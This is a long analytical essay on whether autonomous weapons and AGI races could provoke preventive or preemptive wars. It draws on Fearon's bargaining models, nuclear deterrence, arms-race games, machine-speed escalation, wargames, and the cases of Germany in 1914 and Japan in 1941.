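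In Fearon's theory, a declining state fears a bad peace. Burdette and Demelash count that fear too, because their definition of conflict includes excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger. A state that expects an actual war has an even stronger motive to attack now, because it cannot hope to share in what peace would save. In the example, if Northland is certain that Southland will invade next year whatever happens, a shift of about 5 percentage points is enough to make attacking now the better choice, compared with 16 points if the two could still settle later.

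This last result makes small shifts less reassuring. A 7-point lead in drones would not normally justify a war, but it could affect when a war starts if both sides already expect one. The state of relations between two countries, which has little to do with drones, may then be the main thing to watch.

Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios and conclude that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. In the later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they still conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The models described earlier suggest that this is because a state with a monopoly can attack with its new advantage and knows that the technology works, while a state that is still behind would have to attack a strong rival based on a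 forecast.

No country has a monopoly on autonomous weapons, so the more dangerous of these two situations does not exist today. It could arise if one military learned to direct large cooperative swarms well before its rivals. Bas and Coe's model would then apply directly, and the leading state might attack to keep others from catching up.

### How nuclear weapons change the calculation

The United States, China and Russia, the military powers most often discussed in connection with autonomous weapons, all have nuclear weapons. Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons remove most of what a state could gain from conventional superiority. His reason is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. He argues that a state that can still destroy some of an invader's cities is too dangerous to invade, even for an enemy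 with swarms of drones directed by AGI.

Fearon's main example is North Korea. Its population is about 7 per cent of America's, and its economy is tiny by comparison. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Yet the United States, with thousands more warheads and far better conventional forces, cannot safely invade North Korea and has failed to make it give up its weapons programme.

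In the model, nuclear weapons raise d, the expected share of the stakes that a war would destroy. Suppose a conventional war over the valley destroys a tenth of the stakes and a nuclear war destroys everything. With the 30-point shift from the earlier example, Northland prefers peace once d exceeds about 0.19, which happens when the chance of nuclear escalation is just above 10 per cent. Even if the drones would make Southland certain to win, Northland would prefer peace once the chance of escalation exceeded about 31 per cent.

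The higher d discourages war at both dates because Northland would lose more by attacking now and Southland would lose more by attacking later. Southland therefore gains fewer concessions from its new drones, and a declining state with nuclear weapons has less reason to fear the peace terms it would face later.

Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A country will accept great risk to survive but perhaps not to keep a remote island or a border valley. Better drones could therefore still help a state take such territory from a nuclear power. The gain would be small, though, and a nuclear war would destroy far more than the territory was worth.

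### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Fearon's argument would fail if new technology let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify such a strike:

V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of carrying out the strike. If retaliation would do ten times as much damage as the prize is worth, the attacker needs at least a 91 per cent chance of success, even if I is zero. If it would do a hundred times as much, the attacker needs 99 per cent.

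Fearon doubts that anyone could be confident that a preventive attack would work. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment, and could never rehearse the whole operation. If the attack depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent likely to work, the chance that all worked would be 37 per cent. The defender can also add decoys and find new ways to deliver its weapons. If underwater drones made the oceans transparent, for example, the United States could move missile submarines into Lake Superior and Russia could move some into Lake Baikal.

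In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos are less confident that such countermeasures would arrive in time. The first submarine of the new Columbia class will take about 11 years to build, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. AI might find ways to defeat these systems faster than engineers could modify them. They suggest preparing many different means of retaliation, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, although they accept that this could start an arms race.

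Both sides allow for countermeasures, so they disagree mainly about timing. A breakthrough would have to give an attacker high confidence before the defender had even one reliable way to respond. Today's autonomous weapons fall far short of this. Drones can find trucks and artillery near the front, but a state cannot use them to find every submarine at sea.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first country to control AGI would dominate its rivals in every field and leave them no credible way to retaliate. If so, waiting would mean defeat. Fearon rejects this assumption, and it describes a lead in drones poorly.

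### What leaders believe

A leader might attack because of a mistaken belief that a rival will gain a decisive weapon. Mueller argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that decisions about war depend on what leaders believe about a technology, regardless of what it can really do. In the example, Northland attacks if it expects a shift of more than 16 percentage points. If the true shift were 8 points, Northland would attack if its government overestimated it by a little more than a factor of two. Overestimating what a strike could achieve, or underestimating the damage from a war, could also lead to an attack.

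In March 2025 a RAND researcher told a Senate committee that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI "wins". They also argue that fears of a disarming strike could make states quicker to shoot in a crisis, even if Fearon is right that the fears are unfounded. Predd, Chessen and Smith ran exercises at RAND, described in *Infinite Potential* (2025), in which participants who thought AGI would reward the first country to build it recommended a more aggressive American response. The result fits Mueller's argument, although participants in an exercise risk nothing by being aggressive.

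Chinese leaders may see the danger differently. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay shows that an authoritative Chinese publication takes extreme outcomes seriously, but fear of losing control of AI is different from fear of a rival's weapons. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let the United States get there first and then copy the technology, in which case an attack would destroy something China hoped to use.

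None of this shows that a government is considering a preventive attack. A state that believes AI will decide the balance of power can also spend more, steal secrets or restrict exports, all of which are safer than war. The evidence also concerns AI in general. American budgets for autonomous weapons show that officials have high expectations of them, but not that officials expect the United States to be at an enemy's mercy if it falls behind.

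Public statements can still raise the danger. Clark points out that, given RAND's findings, explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack. Mueller advises the United States not to exaggerate the military effects of AGI while it is ahead, but notes that companies have strong reasons to exaggerate because it attracts investment. Drone manufacturers have a similar incentive when selling to their own country's army, and their claims may alarm neighbouring countries.

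### States without nuclear weapons

Fearon's argument does not apply to most countries, because they have no nuclear weapons. If neither side can retaliate with nuclear weapons, d is lower and a conventional advantage can decide who holds territory, as it did in Nagorno-Karabakh. The shift in power may also be larger, because small states often have weak air defences.

If only the declining state has nuclear weapons, it can attack with less fear of retaliation, but it also has less reason to attack because its nuclear forces already protect it from conquest, though perhaps not from smaller losses or attacks on its allies. If only the rising state has them, the declining state has a great deal to fear from the shift in power and no safe way to prevent it. Conventional retaliation can also deter a strike. Fearon notes that North Korea could devastate Seoul with conventional bombardment, which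 would be a reason for caution even if North Korea had no nuclear weapons.

Many of these countries import their drones, which makes prevention harder. Azerbaijan's Bayraktar drones came from Turkey, so Armenia could not have stopped production without attacking a much stronger country and risking war with its NATO allies. Armenia could have tried to destroy the drones after delivery, but Turkey could have sent more. Imports can also shift power quickly, because the buyer does not have to build factories first.

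Alliances can make up for the lack of nuclear weapons, because attacking a state protected by a nuclear power is riskier if the attacker believes the protector would act. A preventive motive is therefore most dangerous between neighbours that have neither nuclear weapons nor reliable allies, particularly if they already dispute territory. Preventive war over autonomous weapons seems more plausible between such neighbours than between the United States and China, although most of the literature is about those two countries.

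### Drones as a cheap means of attack

Nuclear weapons deter invasion better than they deter small attacks. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack military airfields. Countries used to hit such distant targets mainly with expensive long-range missiles or bombers. Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons, but the threat of nuclear retaliation did not prevent the attack.

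The attack is weaker evidence about preventive strikes in peacetime. Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so Ukraine did not have to weigh the consequences of starting one. Aircraft parked in the open are also easier to damage than scattered workshops, and far easier than software that has been copied. Even so, the attack suggests that a state could reach some targets inside a much stronger country without a comparable air force.

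An attack can be worth trying even if it will probably fail, provided the attacker loses little by trying. Mueller observes that defences deter an attacker only if it would lose something by attacking. In the example, a three-year delay is worth 0.66 to Northland. If Northland lost only 0.02 in carrying out a strike and Southland never retaliated, a strike with a 4 per cent chance of success would benefit Northland on average.

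Retaliation changes this result more than the price of the drones does. If the strike has an even chance of success and Northland would lose 1 from retaliation, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of retaliation is below about 31 per cent. Northland's decision may therefore depend on whether Southland can identify the attacker.

Autonomy could make an attacker harder to identify. A drone that needs no radio link gives investigators no signal to trace back to its operator, and parts that anyone can buy do not reveal who assembled them. But wreckage can still identify the attacker, as Ukrainian experts showed when they examined the software and images in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. An attacked state with only one serious enemy might also respond without waiting for proof.

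Mueller notes that attacks small enough to conceal are likely to do limited damage. A fire at one factory might go unexplained, but it would barely affect a country that makes millions of drones. A campaign large enough to delay production by years would be obvious, and would risk the retaliation that a covert attack is meant to avoid.

The victim may also respond more strongly than the attacker expects. A government might strike a single factory, intending to stop there, but its rival might treat the strike as the start of a war. Mueller warns against secret preventive attacks on a serious adversary unless the attacker is prepared for exposure and escalation. Cheap drones make that warning more important because the victim can use them to strike back.

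A threatened state can make an attack less tempting by spreading production over more sites and keeping spare parts, neither of which threatens anyone else. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend similar resilience for the American AI industry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, restraint and reassurance over threats of preventive war. But ten small factories usually cost more to run than one large one, and the owner pays the extra cost every year, whether or not anyone was planning to attack.

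## Fielding weapons early and striking first in a crisis

A government that fears falling behind is more likely to field its own weapons early, with less testing, than to bomb a rival's factories. Early in 2026 Pete Hegseth urged the US military to follow Elon Musk's method and "accelerate like hell", according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*. If rival governments all rush, they may end up with less reliable weapons and no lead over one another.

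### A model of the race

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a simple model of this problem, though for AGI instead of weapons. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a benefit A. The other receives B, which is usually smaller.

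If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI, or conflict between great powers.

By accelerating alone, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) before it pays the cost. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

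(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose that A is 10, B is 4, x is 0.3 and c is 1. The table gives Northland's payoff first and Southland's second.

| | Southland keeps to the baseline | Southland accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Northland keeps to the baseline | 7, 7 | 4.8, 7.2 |
| Northland accelerates | 7.2, 4.8 | 6, 6 |

Northland does better by accelerating, whether Southland holds back (7.2 rather than 7) or accelerates (6 rather than 4.8). Southland faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 6, although each would have got 7 if both had held back.

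If c is 2, accelerating alone is worth only 6.2, so neither country wants to be the first to abandon restraint. But both could still end up racing. If Northland expects Southland to accelerate, it will bear the cost whether or not it joins the race, and it gets 5 by joining and 3.8 by staying out. A government that considers the race a mistake will therefore still take part if it expects its rival to. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game because restraint and racing are both stable.

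The result changes if the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, with AGI arriving at some unpredictable point. Let r be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. In each such round a country earns R if both hold back and S if it accelerates alone. Mutual restraint is then stable if

[(1 − r)/r] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R − S.

With c at 1 again, the second bracket is 0.2. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the countries can sustain restraint if holding back earns them at least 0.022 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 0.2. The race is easier to avoid when AGI is expected later, because the countries expect to collect the ordinary returns from careful development for longer.

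Root is less hopeful about repeated play. In his first game, the United States and China would grow most by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. He then adds decisive "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each addition makes the competition worse.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an older model of how much safety each competitor in a race would give up. In this model, the danger can grow with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about each other's abilities. If two teams know they are evenly matched, they also know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Openness may therefore encourage haste even where it prevents a war over a secret programme, as it can in Debs and Monteiro's model.

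### What changes when the prize is a weapon

AGI that escaped control could harm everyone, but a faulty drone mostly harms the army that bought it, since it may miss its target or kill the soldiers it was supposed to protect. Suppose, then, that only the country that rushes bears the loss of 2. If Southland rushes, Northland gets 5 by rushing too and 5.8 by testing its weapons fully. Northland should now test fully whatever Southland does, so fear of the rival is no longer a reason to race.

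Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that armed forces want their weapons to work, and that the difficulty of proving AI reliable has been a major obstacle to its adoption by the US military. Despite this caution, an untested drone could still sink the wrong ship in a crisis. Both countries might then suffer in the war that follows, so the harm would be shared, as in the original model.

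A lead in weapons is also worth less if the rival can copy them. If the follower's benefit rises from 4 to 7, the gain from accelerating alone falls from 1.2 to 0.6. That is less than a shared loss of 1, so restraint becomes stable. Russia's rapid adoption of fibre-optic drones suggests that followers can do well.

Ukrainian and Russian units find out within days whether a new drone works, so for them early deployment is partly a form of testing. An army at peace might not discover its drones' faults until a war has begun, so copying Ukraine's fast development is risky for countries that are not fighting.

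Horowitz observes that people tend to overrate a new technology at first and may trust it too little later, after it has improved. In the model, overrating a weapon raises A, so governments would feel the strongest pressure to rush when the weapons were least reliable.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer expected an arms race once a leading country deployed autonomous weapons. Much of the technology is civilian, software is easy to copy or steal, and less scrupulous countries could build crude versions without waiting for reliable ones. They quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except perhaps where events moved too fast for people. He added that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate such decisions to machines. His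 reasoning matches the coordination game, in which each side holds back only as long as it expects the other to do the same.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre disputes the term "arms race" because it normally means that rivals are increasing their forces or military spending unusually fast in response to each other, and AI was then a very small part of military budgets. Drones had become a priority in Pentagon budget plans by 2026, which weakens the budget part of his argument. But a race to cut testing would barely show up in a budget. Scharre worries about that danger too, and on the 80,000 Hours podcast he warned of an arms race in speed, in which each army automates more decisions to keep up with the other.

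### When early deployment prevents a war and when it provokes one

A declining state can avoid decline by fielding weapons early, which gives it less reason to attack, but the timing matters. Suppose that Southland's drones will arrive in two years and raise its chance of winning by 30 percentage points, and that Northland can build drones that raise its own chance by 20 points. As before, war destroys a tenth of the stakes and δ is 0.9.

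| When Northland's drones arrive | Northland's chance of winning this year | Next year | From the third year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 70% | 40% | Northland attacks now |
| At the same time as Southland's | 70% | 70% | 60% | Peace is possible |
| A year before Southland's | 70% | 90% | 60% | Southland attacks now |

If Northland has no drones, it can expect 5.63 from peace and 6.3 from war, so it attacks. If it gets drones at the same time as Southland, it loses only 10 points and can expect up to 7.08 from peace, so it develops drones instead of starting a preventive war.

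If Northland fields its drones a year early, it gains a lead that it knows will fade. Next year it could get 8.1 by fighting and at most 6.76 from peace, so it would attack. Southland can foresee this. If Southland waits, it can get at most the whole valley for one year, followed by a war it will probably lose, which together are worth 1.81 today. Fighting now is worth 2.7, so Southland attacks now, even though it would have been stronger in two years.

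Southland's decision depends on what it expects the rushed drones to do. Exaggerating how well a poorly tested weapon works is therefore especially dangerous, because it may provoke the attack without giving Northland the strength to defeat it.

Early deployment is therefore safest when it matches a rival's progress, and most dangerous when it opens a large but temporary lead. Governments may find it hard to tell which of these they are doing. Northland must guess when Southland will field its drones, and if its guess is a year too early, a programme meant to keep pace will give Northland a lead.

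### The advantage of striking first

Once both countries have deployed their drones, a crisis can create a motive for war unrelated to future strength. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. The prospect of future dealings doesn't make the promise credible, because a dead gunslinger cannot punish the other for breaking it.

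Let p_f be Northland's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s its chance if Southland does. Let c_A and c_B be the two countries' costs of war, measured as shares of the prize. No peaceful split is stable if

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

Suppose that Northland has a 0.60 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.45 chance if Southland does, and that each country would lose the equivalent of 0.05 of the valley by fighting. Northland will attack unless it gets at least 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 of the valley. Southland has a 0.55 chance of winning if it attacks first, so it will attack unless it gets at least 0.50. These shares add up to 1.05, so no division of the valley would keep both countries from attacking.

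The first-strike advantage in this example is 15 percentage points and the combined cost of war is 10, so no split of the valley is stable. If the advantage were 9 points, stable splits would exist, but they would span only 1 per cent of the valley. A small misunderstanding about what the other side would accept could then lead to war.

Powell shows that this is the same commitment problem as the one behind preventive war. A state that decides to keep talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, and its own chance of winning drops as a result. Choosing not to attack causes a shift in power. Suppose that attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by f and being attacked lowers it by f. For very patient states, war follows if

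2f(1 − d) > d.

This is the earlier condition for preventive war with 2f in place of Δ. If war destroys a tenth of the stakes, the threshold is again just over 11 percentage points. Patience is easier to assume here, because the next chance to attack may be hours away and few governments would discount the future much over that time. But in a preventive war only the declining state wants to attack early, whereas a first-strike advantage gives both sides a reason to do so, even if they are equally strong and expect to remain so.

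The two motives can also combine. In the original example, Northland attacks if it expects Southland's chance of winning to rise by at least 16 points. If attacking first also adds 5 points to a country's chance of winning, war today becomes more valuable to Northland, and so does the attack Southland could threaten next year to Southland. The shift needed to cause a war then falls from 16 points to about 5. A lead in guidance software that raised Southland's chance by 7 points would be enough, although it would be too small to justify a preventive war without the first-strike advantage.

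### Whether autonomous weapons reward the first strike

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons will encourage surprise attacks because they put fewer soldiers at risk, can be cheap, and can form swarms that are hard to defend against. A first-strike commitment problem requires that striking first improve a side's chance of winning. Fearon's analysis suggests that only swarms clearly do this, while the other two features reduce the casualties and expense of an attack.

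A swarm could overwhelm an air base or a headquarters before the defenders were ready. In 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix drones, small enough for fighter jets to release in flight. Drones of this size can carry only a few hundred grams, but Altmann and Sauer point out that this may be enough to damage an antenna or kill a political leader. RAND (2020) reports that American planners expect swarms to give them a decisive advantage over opponents that lack them. An advantage over opponents without swarms does not show, however, that one well-armed power would gain much by striking another first.

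The incentive to strike first also depends on what the attacker has to destroy. A surprise attack could destroy most of an air force's uncrewed jets in a morning if they are kept at two bases, but an army with 50,000 small drones spread among its units would still have most of them afterward. So although cheap drones can increase the reward for striking first, they can also reduce it if their owner does not depend on a few vulnerable command posts.

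Fearon also mentions that if offensive weapons make complete victory and complete defeat both more likely, and stalemate less likely, states that care most about survival may become more reluctant to fight. Drones have so far done little to make the war in Ukraine more decisive, so this effect may be weak for now.

Fearon doubts that leaders often see attacking as the best choice whatever the other side does. In July 1914 many European leaders believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Striking first also had political disadvantages, and military worries about who would strike first became important only late in the crisis. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle, and Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* likewise describes advantages that exceed the costs of war as rare. Experience offers less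 reassurance about new weapons such as large swarms, which nobody has yet deployed, so leaders cannot point to years of peace with them.

### Fighting at machine speed

Michael Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills*, which he also presented in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, examines how autonomous weapons could affect deterrence by speeding up combat and weakening human control. In NTI's *Risky Business*, he explains that fighting at machine speed can speed up defeat as well as victory. A leader who expects to lose within hours has little time to check whether an attack has really begun, and may strike first or authorize commanders or machines in advance to respond.

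Navies already let automatic missile defences fire without a person approving each shot. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) warns that as combat gets faster, people who must approve or supervise each attack could become a liability. Militaries would then be under pressure to give the same permission to weapons that attack ships or bases.

Altmann and Sauer imagine two rival swarms close together during a severe crisis. Each must react to an attack within a split second, or it may be destroyed before it can fire. One misidentifies a flash of sunlight as a rocket and shoots, and the other shoots back. Altmann and Sauer compare this to two pricing programs on Amazon that drove the price of a biology textbook to $23.7 million in 2011, and to the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices. Nobody has the authority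 to suspend a battle between two countries the way stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too fast.

The comparison with trading programs shows that automated systems can interact in ways their designers did not intend, but it is less useful for estimating how often weapons would do so. Trading programs are built to act constantly, whereas a navy can program its drones to retreat when a situation is unclear, and would have a strong reason to do so in peacetime. Although an army cannot test its drones against an enemy's secret software, as Altmann and Sauer point out, it can test whether the drones mistake sunlight for a rocket.

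Early deployment is more dangerous in a crisis because rare errors can add up. Suppose two fleets of drones meet 1,000 times a day during a month-long crisis, and one meeting in 100,000 leads to a mistaken shot. The chance of at least one such shot would be 26 per cent. If further testing had cut the error rate to one in a million, the chance would have been 3 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a fault too rare to appear in a short trial could still cause a mistaken shot once a large force is in use.

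A mistaken shot would not necessarily lead to war. If the exchange stopped long enough, governments could still decide that a few lost drones were not worth fighting over. The danger of war is greatest if the weapons are set to keep responding to each other, or if the first shots destroy something a government cannot ignore.

Speed also weakens a common reason for optimism about crises. In some models, neither side wants to attack unless it expects the other to. Fearon considers this problem easy to solve because the two governments can talk to each other. But they could not talk in the second or two that a swarm might have to react. They would need to agree beforehand on how their drones should behave, and each would have to believe that the other's software followed the agreement.

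### Delegation and nuclear danger

The best-known argument for keeping people involved comes from nuclear warning systems, not autonomous weapons. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought there was an even chance that the attack was real. But ground radars detected nothing, and he could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He correctly reported a malfunction.

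A machine might have treated the warning as real. Horowitz worries that automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, could also make a future officer less sceptical than Petrov. He also gives reasons to think the danger is overstated. Leaders want to keep control over escalation, tired people make errors too, and software that detected a launch sooner could give a president more time to think.

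Horowitz's 2026 article concludes that the risks a country takes will depend mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A country that is sure it could retaliate has little reason to automate its nuclear response, but one that doubts its submarines or mobile missiles would survive an attack may accept more dangerous automation. He acknowledges that no empirical evidence yet settles the question. His argument suggests that autonomous weapons could do the most harm in the search for submarines, where drones might push their owner's rival into a hastier nuclear posture even if they never found one.

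In theory, deliberately delegating the decision to fire can also strengthen deterrence. Horowitz imagines the Cuban missile crisis with autonomous American ships that would fire automatically on any Soviet ship that crossed the blockade line. If Soviet leaders had believed this, the decision to start a war would have been theirs alone. A declining state that could bind itself this way would also lose its motive for preventive war.

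It is hard to make a rival believe that machines will carry out a threat. Soviet leaders might have suspected a bluff, and a modern government could not prove what its software would do. If the rival dismisses the threat and acts anyway, the machines may start the war they were meant to prevent.

Scharre gives another reason to keep people in charge during a crisis. A commander can tell an officer to act in self-defence but not to start a war, and the officer will understand even though the instruction is vague. Scharre doubts that AI would weigh the consequences as an officer would, and thinks more autonomy would make a crisis more likely to escalate.

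### What wargames have found

A RAND study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), used a wargame to explore a future crisis in East Asia between countries with autonomous forces. Players changed how much freedom they gave their machines to show resolve, and the machines' speed then caused escalation the players had not intended. The study is the closest thing to a direct test of the argument about machine speed, but it was a single exploratory game and cannot separate the effect of speed from that of the scenario or the players. Nobody knows how well the imagined machines resembled real ones.

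Altmann and Sauer cite earlier wargames to support their view that uncrewed systems make leaders more willing to use force. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals respond to crises in which an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone responded with more restraint than those that lost a crewed aircraft. A government may therefore send drones where it would not have sent pilots, but be less inclined to retaliate when it loses them.

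Lin-Greenberg's comparison makes the cause easier to identify because he varied the type of aircraft. But the drones in his games did not choose their own targets, and his players had time to discuss what to do, which a battle between swarms might not allow. Participants in RAND's AGI exercises, who play senior members of the US National Security Council, also have time to deliberate, and the players in all these games risk nothing.

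### How rarely states strike first

Preemptive wars have been very rare. *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), by the political scientist Dan Reiter, identifies three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Reiter argues that fear of an attack often pushes leaders to look for a way to avoid war, and that striking first is politically damaging. In 1973 Israel's government expected an attack but chose not to strike first, partly because it did not want to lose American support.

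*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure, but it counts preemptive and preventive wars together. Its best estimate is 29 per cent of 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the definitions. The two counts are compatible if most of those wars were preventive, which would fit Fearon's view that preventive motives have been more common and more important than preemptive ones.

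Reiter's result weakens the claim that a first-strike advantage alone will turn crises into wars, because many governments have had such an advantage and not attacked. But his three cases of preemptive war include one of the most destructive wars in history, so the expected harm may be high even if such wars are rare. The leaders he studied also usually had hours or days to consider how their allies and their own people would view an attack. If a government has already set its weapons to return fire automatically, its leaders may consider those reactions too late to prevent an exchange of fire.

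## Wars launched before a rival's new forces were ready

Several governments have gone to war after deciding that a rival's rearmament would soon leave them weaker. They feared muskets, warships, railways and larger armies. These forces resemble autonomous drones more closely than nuclear weapons do, because they could change who would win a war without making war suicidal.

In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy warns against confusing a preventive motive with a preventive war. Leaders may want to fight before a rival grows stronger and still not attack, and when war does follow, it usually has other causes too. Levy calls a war preventive when the preventive motive was its main cause, though he cannot think of one in which that motive would have been enough on its own.

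### Germany and the Russian army, 1914

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Its war plan relied on defeating France in about six weeks, before the slower Russian army was ready, but Russia would soon be able to mobilize much faster. Russia's "Great Programme", which its parliament approved in the summer of 1914, would enlarge the peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry troops to the German border sooner. According to Levy, German commanders were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia on its own, but feared that by 1917 they might lose to Russia and France together.

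Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had wanted war for some time. He told the Kaiser at a meeting in December 1912 that war was inevitable and "the sooner, the better", according to a record published by German History in Documents and Images. Admiral Tirpitz wanted to wait 18 months for the navy to be ready. Moltke replied that it would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep worsening because Germany's rivals could afford to arm faster. Some historians think this meeting set Germany on course for war, while others point out that few preparations followed. Germany stayed at peace for another 20 months, so Moltke's wish to fight before its rivals grew stronger was not enough by itself to start a war.

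In the spring of 1914 Moltke made the same case to Gottlieb von Jagow, the head of the foreign ministry. According to Mental Floss, a popular history site, Moltke saw "no alternative" to a preventive war while Germany could still win. On 29 July, in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) pressed the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, to mobilise against Russia, and accepted that this would probably bring in France.

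Bethmann Hollweg later agreed that the motive had mattered. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) quotes a private conversation of February 1918 in which the former chancellor said that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He said the generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time. By 1918 he had an obvious reason to blame the generals, but he had little reason to invent a preventive motive, since it made Germany look more responsible for the war.

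Germany had other options. It had enlarged its army in 1913, though it was struggling to pay for more. Bethmann Hollweg thought only an understanding with Britain could have prevented the war. Germany could also have planned to defend both borders instead of invading France. It ended up fighting on two fronts for more than three years, which suggests its generals were too pessimistic about what would happen if their plan became unworkable.

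*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) shows that historians still disagree about who was fighting a preventive war in 1914. Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany was, but finds similar thinking among Russian and French leaders. Dale Copeland replies that France and Russia would have preferred no war and mobilised because they thought one was only days away, a motive closer to preemption. He sees a preventive motive in Germany, which he thinks preferred a continental war to a local one against Serbia because this might be its last good chance.

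Stephen Schuker doubts that the German fear was reasonable. German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once its army was ready, and he does not think an undefined future threat is enough to call a war preventive. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, finds German fears of a rearmed Russia more understandable. In Fearon's theory, a declining state can have reason to start a war even if it does not expect an invasion. A stronger Russia could have forced Germany and Austria to give way in the Balkans without attacking. Schuker's objection therefore does not refute Fearon's explanation, although it makes it hard to argue that Germany acted in self-defence.

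Several sides can share responsibility for a war through reckless decisions, even when one of them had a preventive motive. Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, reports that the belief in full German responsibility for the First World War, which took hold in the Allied countries within weeks of the invasion of Belgium, is eroding.

Russia's behaviour fits the theory less well than Germany's. In the model, the rising state offers everything it can to avoid a war before it is ready. Russia instead backed Serbia and mobilised in July 1914, three years before its programme was due to finish. Levy asks why Russia did not try to delay the war, and suggests that the two countries may have misjudged the changing balance, looked at different parts of it, or put domestic politics first.

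### Japan and the American navy, 1941

In July 1940 the US Congress approved a naval expansion of about 70 per cent, which Japan could not match. Japanese naval planners estimated that the ratio of their fleet to the American one would fall from about 70 per cent in 1941 to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. They had long regarded 70 per cent as the minimum they needed for a defensive war in the western Pacific.

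Japan's limited oil reserves created a second, even closer deadline. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice cut off oil sales. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States and had reserves for about two years.

At a meeting of military and civilian leaders on 1 November 1941, the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, was asked when Japan could fight and win. "Now!" he answered, adding that the time for war would not come later. Four days later the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, told a conference attended by the emperor that in two years Japan would have no oil for its forces and that it might become a "third-class nation". These leaders were not confident of victory. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned in 1940 that he could promise success for only six months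 to a year.

A rough calculation suggests that the oil mattered more than the ships. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two fleets' combined strength, Japan's chance would have fallen from 41 to 23 per cent by 1944. If, as in the example of Northland and Southland, war destroys a tenth of the stakes and both sides discount the future by a tenth a year, a fall of 18 points is just too small to make war rational, even within a single year. When the fall is spread over three years, there are many deals that both sides would prefer to war. But if Japan's ships run out of fuel after two years and its chance drops to zero, fighting is worth 3.7 to Japan and the best possible peace only 2.7.

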